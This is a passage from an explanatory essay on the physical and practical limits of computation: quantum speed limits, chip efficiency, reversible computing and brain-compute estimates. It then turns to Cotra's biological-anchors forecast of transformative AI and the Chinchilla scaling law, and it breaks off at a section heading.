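Energy also limits how fast a physical system can change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a quantum system needs at least this long to reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one:

> t ≥ h/4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. The proof applies to an isolated system with discrete energy levels and takes three steps:

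1. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels Eₙ, each with a probability pₙ. After a time t, its overlap with the starting state is S = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h). The two states are fully distinguishable when S = 0.
2. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = 2πEₙt/h for each level and adding up the levels, weighted by pₙ, gives Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.
3. When S = 0, its real and imaginary parts are both zero. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/4E.

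A system can alternate between two states at this rate, but it can run through a long sequence of different states only half as fast. Margolus and Levitin conclude that an extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second to a computer.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s: mc²/h bits per second for a computer of mass m, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. He based it on the uncertainty principle for energy and time, a use of the principle that other physicists have largely disputed, as the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes. The later theorem gives a figure only four times as high. Bremermann, like Carnot, reasoned from a faulty premise to a conclusion that later work largely upheld.

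The Margolus-Levitin theorem is correct, but it limits how often a system can reach a fully distinguishable state, and a computation need not do that at every step. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that holds many successive stages of one calculation in superposition and advances them together. It passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many steps the calculation has, so the ratio of speed to energy can grow without limit. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed. Deriving a limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals travel.

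### Memory and distance

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein supplied a limit on storage, which he derived from the thermodynamics of black holes. The number of bits in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E is at most:

> I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is h/2π, c is the speed of light, and E includes the energy of the sphere's mass. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Black holes reach the bound, but ordinary objects are far below it.

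The speed of light limits how quickly parts of a computer can communicate. Light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. A signal takes at least a microsecond, or about 1,800 cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres wide.

This delay limits how much time parallel processors can save. In t steps, signals from about t³ processors can reach a given point in three-dimensional space. Each processor can do at most t steps of work, so together they can contribute about t⁴ operations to one answer. A calculation of 10¹² operations therefore needs at least about 1,000 steps. On a flat chip, the exponent is 3 instead of 4, so the same calculation needs at least about 10,000 steps. Markov, who credits the result to a 1988 paper by Fisher, found it reasonably tight after reviewing many loose limits. The result limits how soon one answer can arrive, but a larger computer can still work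 on more problems at once.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these results to calculate the most computation that one kilogram of matter in one litre could perform. The kilogram holds 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by E = mc². If all that energy went into computing, the Margolus-Levitin theorem would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, whether the computer had a few fast parts or many slow ones.

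Lloyd estimated the computer's memory by counting the distinguishable states of radiation with the same energy and volume, and got 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, nearly 10¹¹ times fewer than the Bekenstein bound allows. The radiation would be at about 590 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. To erase its errors, even if it made fewer than one in 10¹⁰ operations, the computer would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun.

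Lloyd did not expect anyone to build a computer that reaches his limit. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each FLOP takes a thousand bit operations, that is still about 10¹⁵ times what a gigawatt of today's chips can do. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity would limit a one-kilogram computer to 10⁴² operations per second if it worked one step at a time. This is several hundred million times lower than Lloyd's limit, but still too high to matter for planning a data centre.

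Nobody knows whether a useful computer could come close to such figures. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only highly constrained quantum states reach the speed bound. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) notes that a useful computer also needs far more structure than a system that merely passes through distinct states.

### Limits on present chips

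Nearly all processors today use CMOS, a technology in which transistors and wires charge and discharge with every switch and lose almost all of the stored energy as heat. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could become:

1. A transistor must store more than Landauer's minimum, or thermal noise will flip it by accident. They put the energy per switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules.
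2. A 4-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 switches.
3. The wires take energy in proportion to their length, their capacitance per metre and the square of the voltage. With middle values for every input, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.
4. Sampling across all the ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. After an adjustment for precision, that is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, give or take a factor of five.

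Like the limit for single-junction solar cells, this calculation covers only one kind of device. It leaves out chips that compute with light or analogue signals, compute inside their memory, or recover their switching energy.

Other engineers see less room for improvement. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023) put conventional CMOS only about ten times away from its ultimate limit. Frank and Edwards (2025) report in *Industry perspective* that industry roadmaps project only a doubling of efficiency over the next dozen years. These figures concern the energy of individual devices and gates. Ho and colleagues also count savings from simpler circuits and shorter wires, which may explain part of the gap. Frank and Edwards work for Vaire Computing, which is developing an alternative to conventional CMOS, so they have an interest in reporting a low limit.

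Chips are still improving in the laboratory, though slowly by past standards. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM announced a chip technology with nearly twice the density of its 2021 predecessor and up to 70% better energy efficiency. IBM expects it could reach the market within about five years.

Moving data often takes more energy than computing with it. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares the two on a 7-nanometre chip, where a 32-bit operation takes about 1.3 picojoules (1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules) and fetching 64 bits from ordinary off-chip memory takes about 1,300. The chip must do about a thousand operations with the data from each fetch before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetching. Faster memory placed close to the processor lowers that number to between about 190 and 340.

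Lee and Bruck warn that physics may cap the growth of AI in this way. But their figures depend on distance, voltage and design, so the difficulty is with present computers and is not a law of physics. Engineers can shorten the distance by putting processors inside the memory. The maker of one such product reported a twentyfold gain in efficiency, but an independent evaluation found that it used 11 to 20% less energy on some database tasks and 58% more on others.

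### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, and in principle a computer need not erase any. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information. A Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The outputs determine the inputs, so the gate loses no information.

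Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this can carry out any computation. A long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, but the computer can copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards to restore the memory to its original state. This takes roughly twice as many steps.

To save energy in practice, a reversible chip must also change its voltages gradually, so that it can recover the charge instead of losing it as heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, says that energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a chip at half the speed uses about half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power. FirstPrinciples gives the example of two half-speed chips that together do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that AI suits this approach because many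 processors can share the work.

The saving requires far more hardware. On a fixed power supply, total speed rises only with the square root of the number of chips. An operator who wanted 1,000 times as much computation from the same gigawatt would need a million times as many chips, each running at a thousandth of the speed.

Vaire's first test chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early silicon as proof of concept, while Vaire believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. A 30% saving is far from that, and it leaves the chip's energy use far above Landauer's limit. A reversible chip would have to use less energy than that limit allows before it could do more than an ideal conventional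 computer.

A reversible computer would still face the limits on memory and signal speed. Even if its calculations avoided Landauer's limit, it would have to erase its errors, and erasing each one would dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy.

### How much room is left?

The table shows how long three estimates of the remaining room would last if energy efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years.

| Estimate | Room for improvement | Years until used up |
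|---|---|---|
| Sandia National Laboratories: devices in conventional CMOS, from 2023 | 10 times | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues: whole CMOS processors, from the H100 | about 200 times | 21 |
| Forethought: Landauer's limit at 10 erasures per FLOP, from 2025 | about 3 million times | 58 |

A forecast that conventional chips will keep improving at this rate until 2050 therefore conflicts with the first two estimates, while a forecast to 2035 conflicts only with the lowest one. Neither of the two estimates may apply to new kinds of hardware.

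Forethought also estimated how far AI could progress through other routes, in a note it describes as rough. The estimates are in effective compute and ignore regulation and other human constraints. Better chips could multiply effective compute by about 10⁶, and better software by about 10¹², possibly more. Making more chips could add a factor of about 10⁵ using energy captured on Earth, and a further 10⁹ using all the energy the Sun gives off. Excluding this last factor, the total is about 10²³.

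The figure for energy on Earth assumes that AI chips could go from using 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity to 10–30%, and that solar power could expand the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. If AI's electricity use grew as fast as investment in AI hardware, which Genewein and colleagues estimate multiplies by 2.5 each year, the first hundredfold increase would take five years. Power stations and money are therefore likely to constrain forecasts for the next decade well before Landauer's limit does.

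Energy also sets a minimum price for computation. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Even if the chips are free, that pays for only about 10²² 16-bit operations at the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. A training run of 10³⁵ such operations would need about $10 trillion of electricity. This constrains very long extrapolations, though only for conventional chips at that electricity price.

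### Have the limits held?

Nobody has violated Landauer's limit or the Margolus-Levitin theorem where their premises hold, partly because no practical machine comes close enough to these limits to test them. Markov describes superconducting circuits that dissipate less than kT ln 2 per operation, but they are reversible, so Landauer's limit does not apply to them. According to Markov, Lloyd's calculation implies that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, could continue for another 150 years, and a similar calculation by Krauss implies 600 years. The industry's own estimate in 2014 was 10 to 20 years.

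Engineering limits have been less reliable. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and Abbe's formula implied that their 193-nanometre lasers could not produce features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Engineers altered the masks to compensate for the blur and used the same lasers down to the 14-nanometre generation of chips. In the early 2000s the industry projected in its roadmap that current leaking through idle transistors would soon dominate power use. Engineers then changed the shape of the transistor, and a 2014 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

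Forecasters also missed limits that did apply. The roadmap once predicted processors running at 10 GHz, but heat kept them at 3 to 4 GHz. The estimates for CMOS could also be wrong in either direction, so a forecaster should treat them as informed guesses about one technology.

### Operations and intelligence

One objection is that operations per second do not measure intelligence, because physical limits count every change of state, whether or not it helps to solve a problem. *A Computational Model for Quantum Measurement* gives a count of 3 × 10³⁰ operations per second for a single isolated electron, none of them useful. All the computers people have built perform at most 10²³ operations per second combined.

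Increasing the number of useful operations does not always help either. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) argues that intelligence has to be judged by the problems it can solve, and gives the example of a checkers program that already plays perfectly, which extra computation cannot improve. A better algorithm can also solve a harder problem with the same number of operations, which is why Forethought finds more room for improvement in software than in chips. Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring how much an AI system learns per joule, but they warn that the result depends on the benchmark and is not a universal score for intelligence.

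The objection is correct, but a limit on operations can still rule out a task when we know how many operations the task requires. Suppose a problem has 400 yes-or-no choices and a computer has to test every combination. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. *Computational capacity of the universe* applies Lloyd's formulas to everything in the universe and finds that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. No computer will finish that search unless it exploits a loophole like Jordan's on an enormous scale. A cleverer method might find the answer without testing every combination, and then the limit would not matter.

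To limit intelligence in the same way, we would need to know the least computation that intelligence requires. Nobody has derived this minimum from physics, and it is probably not very high, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

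## What do brains and evolution show about the computation AI needs?

The human brain is an existence proof for general intelligence. It weighs about 1.5 kilograms, runs on 20 watts, and can learn within a few decades to write software, prove theorems and design aeroplanes. Such abilities therefore do not require a gigawatt of power or a million years of practice.

The brain shows that a design this capable is possible, but not that people can find one that works as well. Birds, similarly, showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's design, and nobody knows how much of that search engineers would have to repeat. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate separately how much computation it takes to run a brain and how much it takes to produce one.

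### Running a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares the problem to building a brick bridge. If the only bridge across the river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

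His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. Carlsmith's shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* sets out the arithmetic:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses.
2. Each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal on the neuron that receives it takes between 1 and 100 FLOP. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
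4. Modelling each neuron's "decision" to fire takes between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range again.

Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within this range too. He expects the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

He also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from vision. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second, which is about as fast as people recognise them. His middle guesses are that this task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that a network would need 100 times as much computation to match a person. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and similar estimates based on the retina range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

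Landauer's limit suggests an upper bound, since a computer running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The bound isn't strict, because the brain might compute in ways that erase few bits. But several, though not all, of the experts Carlsmith asked about this method were quite confident that the true requirement is far lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist expects the limit to give a large overestimate, because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send a single bit.

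Carlsmith's informed guess is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. Estimates he collected from other researchers range from 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. The highest is for simulating individual molecules, and nobody knows how much of that detail matters. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

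Present hardware is fast enough to reach most of these figures. At the efficiency estimated earlier for a chip of late 2026, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 60 watts, three times what the brain uses. A one-gigawatt data centre could supply 16 million times that rate, although matching a brain also takes memory, fast communication and, above all, the software.

*Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* replies to Tim Dettmers, who estimated that a brain's algorithms need at least 10²¹ FLOP/s and concluded that they were out of reach for the century. The same gigawatt data centre could now run about 16 brains at that rate. His conclusion also assumed that no machine could do the same tasks with less computation, which evidence from brains cannot establish. A reader commented on the same post that evolution had to make the brain run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so much of its structure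 may have little to do with intelligence.

### A lifetime of learning

A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplies this by Carlsmith's central figure:

> 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

The gigawatt data centre could do this much computation in about a minute. The training run in the earlier example uses 35 times as much.

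A lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP may be enough for a person, but it was not enough for the AI systems of 2020. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, perhaps including some grasp of faces, objects and language, and the lifetime figure leaves out the computation needed to find that starting point. The figure also applies only if the learner gets as much from its experience as a child does. Cotra notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft, had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

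The starting point is small, since the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. But its size doesn't make it easy to find, because there are 2 to the power of 6 billion possible files that size, and hardly any would build a brain.

If Carlsmith's central figure is right, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for a learner that starts where a human baby starts. It is not an upper bound for a machine that starts from nothing, which might need more, or a lower bound, because a better learner might need less.

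### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain does its work with close to the minimum energy that physics allows for a device of its size. Cannell calculates that a reliable signal needs about one electronvolt per nanometre of wire. The brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring carrying about 10 bits a second, which comes to roughly one watt. Operations at its synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses 10 to 20 watts, so Cannell puts it within about a factor of ten of the limit.

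He used this to argue against a sudden leap in AI capability. If brains were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could improve a millionfold after AI had matched a person. If brains are close to the limit, chips that match a brain will have little room left to improve. Gietelink Oldenziel calls the claims "radical" in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, and they drew a detailed rebuttal.

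*The brain is not close to thermodynamic limits* accepts that representing a reliable bit may take far more energy than Landauer's minimum. But a device could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only the minimum has to become heat. Cannell also estimated that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes thousands of electronvolts, assuming the device uses analogue signals as synapses do. For a digital device, the thermodynamic minimum is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

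Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which don't reuse the energy of their signals, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. With that qualification, the claim is plausible. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for conventional chips is about 3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about a sixth as many. But the brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the claim.

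Even if Cannell is right about conventional hardware, energy per operation doesn't establish his conclusion, because it limits neither how many operations a task requires, which depends on the algorithm, nor how much power people can supply. Cannell himself estimated that software as good as the brain's would use about a kilowatt per agent on existing chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one agent continuously would cost about $880 a year, far less than a salary. As an analogy, one commenter noted that birds fly a long way on few calories, but planes burn cheap fuel and cross the Atlantic much faster.

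### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wanted to forecast transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defines in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms. Then she projected how fast spending would grow, hardware would get cheaper and algorithms would improve, to estimate when someone could afford to train it.

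Nobody knew the first number, so she made six guesses based on biology, called anchors, and gave each a probability. Three of them assume a neural network that does about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain. They differ in horizon, which is roughly how much experience the network needs to measure how well one attempt went. The horizon is short for a chatbot predicting the next word, since each guess can be checked immediately, and long for running a company, where it may take years to learn whether a plan was good.

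For these three, training compute is the FLOP per second of experience, times the seconds in each attempt, times the number of attempts. Suppose the network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, each attempt takes a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds), and training takes one attempt for each of the network's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The total is 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³⁸ FLOP.

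| Anchor | Basis | Median, in FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A person's 32 years, multiplied by about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Attempts of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Attempts of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Attempts of 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
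| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor includes a thousandfold increase to allow for machines learning less efficiently than children. Cotra still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because companies could already have afforded training runs on that scale and had not produced transformative AI.

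### Evolution as a ceiling

The evolution anchor is the forecast's closest thing to an upper bound on the computation AI needs. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so engineers who repeated the whole process on computers should be able to produce it too, and they could probably find shortcuts.

Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical ancestor was tiny, so she uses the nematode worm as the model. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any moment, and she assumes each performs 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast on Astral Codex Ten, gives the figure as 10⁴⁵, which does not match Cotra's report.

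There are good reasons to think 10⁴¹ FLOP is more than enough. Cotra notes that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar learned to play a complex strategy game with only about 10²³ FLOP of training, an amount evolution uses in a hundredth of a second at the rate Cotra estimates.

But the calculation counts only the computation inside brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world the animals lived in, since evolution had a real planet to use. Sempere does not know how large the omission is but thinks it could be many orders of magnitude.

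Evolution may also have been lucky on Earth. However rarely it produces humanlike intelligence, people could only find themselves on a planet where it had done so. The same selection effect undermined the collider safety argument. If humanlike intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets that have animals with neurons, a blind search would take an expected 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to measure the effect of Sempere's objection but made little progress. They tried instead to put an upper limit on evolution's total computation, using the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Converting energy to computation at the brain's rate gave them 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and at the whole body's rate 2 × 10⁴⁰, both a little below Cotra's figure. But about 3 × 10³³ joules of sunlight have reached the Earth in 600 million years,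 which at 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule would allow about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so their lower totals must depend on further assumptions. They describe the work as a draft.

Cotra put the chance that transformative AI would need more computation than the anchor at about 10%, and thought 25% was defensible, so she did not treat it as a strict bound. The anchor is also extremely loose. The gigawatt data centre would take about 200 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations, so only much better algorithms could make such a target achievable.

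### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors method. The method proceeds as if developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which he thinks unlikely. It also treats computation as the only major obstacle, though suitable training data may be harder to obtain. He therefore used it to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could assign to different AI timelines, rather than to find the most likely year.

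| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

Cotra projects that companies could afford almost the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and the computation in the evolution anchor by 2100. If computation was the obstacle, it would be gone by then, and researchers would have had decades to work on the other obstacles. The argument is weaker for 2036, because long-horizon training might still be too expensive.

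These bounds constrain opinions and are much looser than Carnot's. Nothing in biology rules out a probability of 20% for 2060. Karnofsky has to judge how likely the other obstacles are to be overcome once computation is plentiful, and the anchors do not help with that.

### What happened to the forecast

Cotra's central date was in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, and Alexander reports that most estimates now lie between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He attributes the difference to faster growth in effective compute, based on an analysis by John Crox with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

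Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about three. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were fairly close.

The assumption came mainly from one paper, which found that the compute needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Later research found faster gains on harder tasks, which had more room for improvement. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this assumption than on any other part of the model.

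A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range was around 10³⁵, so effective compute had to grow by a factor of 10¹². That takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives a date of 2042, and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. A thousandfold error in the anchor changes the date by less, about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

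With the corrected inputs, Crox gets a date of about 2030. Alexander considers this a success for the method, since correcting two inputs turns a bad forecast into one that would have looked prescient. However, Crox corrected a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. That version accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which alone had moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander says the new date matches current opinion, but 2030 has not arrived, and current opinion could be wrong.

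Alexander also suggests that the short-horizon anchor has failed, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours but haven't transformed the world. However, Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. She allowed that skills learned from feedback within seconds might carry over to much longer tasks. If current systems learned to do hours of work this way, that supports the short-horizon anchor.

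### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued that no such calculation could be informative, because a machine designed differently from brains and evolution might need a very different amount of computation. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the comparison irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that, when pressed for an anchor of his own, he placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of evolution. By Cotra's figures, that is between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is too wide a range to give a date.

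Alexander replies that the new methods had not appeared by early 2026. Progress had mostly followed the expected trends, driven by larger data centres and steadily better algorithms. He counts one exception, around 2024, when developers found that models answer better if they do more computation while working on a problem. He thinks this change was too small to explain the error in the date.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that this was the kind of change he had predicted, because it added a way to improve AI without a larger training run. They also object to the averaging. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five, but if each is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the typical error is a factor of several million. Combining several anchors helps when they are all imperfect measurements of the same quantity, but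 it is hard to see how the computation inside nematodes measures anything about AI. On this view, a method that includes nematodes in its estimate is suspect even where its answers look sensible.

Alexander replies that the odd anchors hardly mattered, because the extremes cancel out and removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one leaves the forecast almost unchanged. This protects the forecast, but much of the objection still holds, because it means that evolution and the genome contributed almost nothing to the date. When the forecast was new, the blogger Nostalgebraist had made the related criticism that a seemingly complicated model depended on one or two inputs, some of them rough guesses. He was mostly concerned with the price of hardware, but he also singled out algorithmic progress.

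Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late. He had reasoned that either existing methods would succeed early or people would find better ones before the 2050s. So far the first has looked more likely, which supports his general argument more than his expectation of a new method.

### The ceiling and the date

Cotra's estimated date now looks about twenty years too late. Her ceiling is a separate claim, that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Nothing since then has refuted it, because nobody has come near that much computation. For example, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be worth about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms. That exceeds the median for the lifetime anchor, but it is about 400 times below the short-horizon median and 4 × 10¹² times below the evolution anchor.

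If transformative AI arrives soon, the ceiling will have been correct but far above the computation actually needed. New methods cannot make the ceiling false, since they can only reduce the computation required. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against the forecast date than against the ceiling. The serious doubts about the ceiling are Sempere's, about how much computation it would take to simulate the environment, and the possibility that evolution was lucky.

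Karnofsky's minimum of 10% for 2036 looks safe, and even cautious, but his maximum of 50% looks too low, because a central date of about 2030 implies a higher probability. One would expect an error in this direction, because ruling out an early date requires a lower bound on the computation needed, and an existence proof cannot provide one. Carlsmith had noticed the same problem in his own estimates, where it was easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

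## How far can scaling laws be extended?

Cotra based her estimates of the computation AI needs on brains and evolution. Researchers can also measure AI itself. They train a range of small models, fit a curve to their performance and extend it to models that nobody has trained yet. A scaling law is a formula fitted in this way that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute.

A scaling law gives only a soft bound. It summarizes the results of one way of building and training models, and extending it assumes that this method will keep giving the same returns at sizes nobody has tried. Unlike Carnot's limit, it does not follow from a law of nature, so developers could beat it by finding a better method.

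A scaling law is more useful as a lower bound on future performance than as an upper bound. Developers who find a better method will use it, and those who don't can still use the old one with more compute. The lower bound can fail too, if performance falls below the predicted curve or if money, chips or data run out.

### The Chinchilla formula

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that came next. At a loss of L, the geometric average of those probabilities is e^(−L). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data or compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

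They also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With a thousand times as much compute, the model should be about 32 times as large and trained on about 32 times as much data. The earlier rule called for a model 166 times as large and 6 times as much data.

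The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule, so a model measured partway through still had a high learning rate and performed worse than a model whose whole schedule fitted the shorter run. This made training on less text seem less effective than it was, which contributed to the advice to favour model size. Other developers took the law as a fact about language models, although it described one training procedure.

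Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. They also fitted a formula to their results:

> L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

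For Chinchilla itself, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion:

1. N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the penalty for finite size is 406.4/4,870 = 0.083.
2. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the penalty for finite training is 410.7/2,520 = 0.163.
3. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

At that loss, the model typically gives the true next token a probability of about 14%. Under the formula, this could rise to at most about 18%, with a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text.

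### Different curves through the same points

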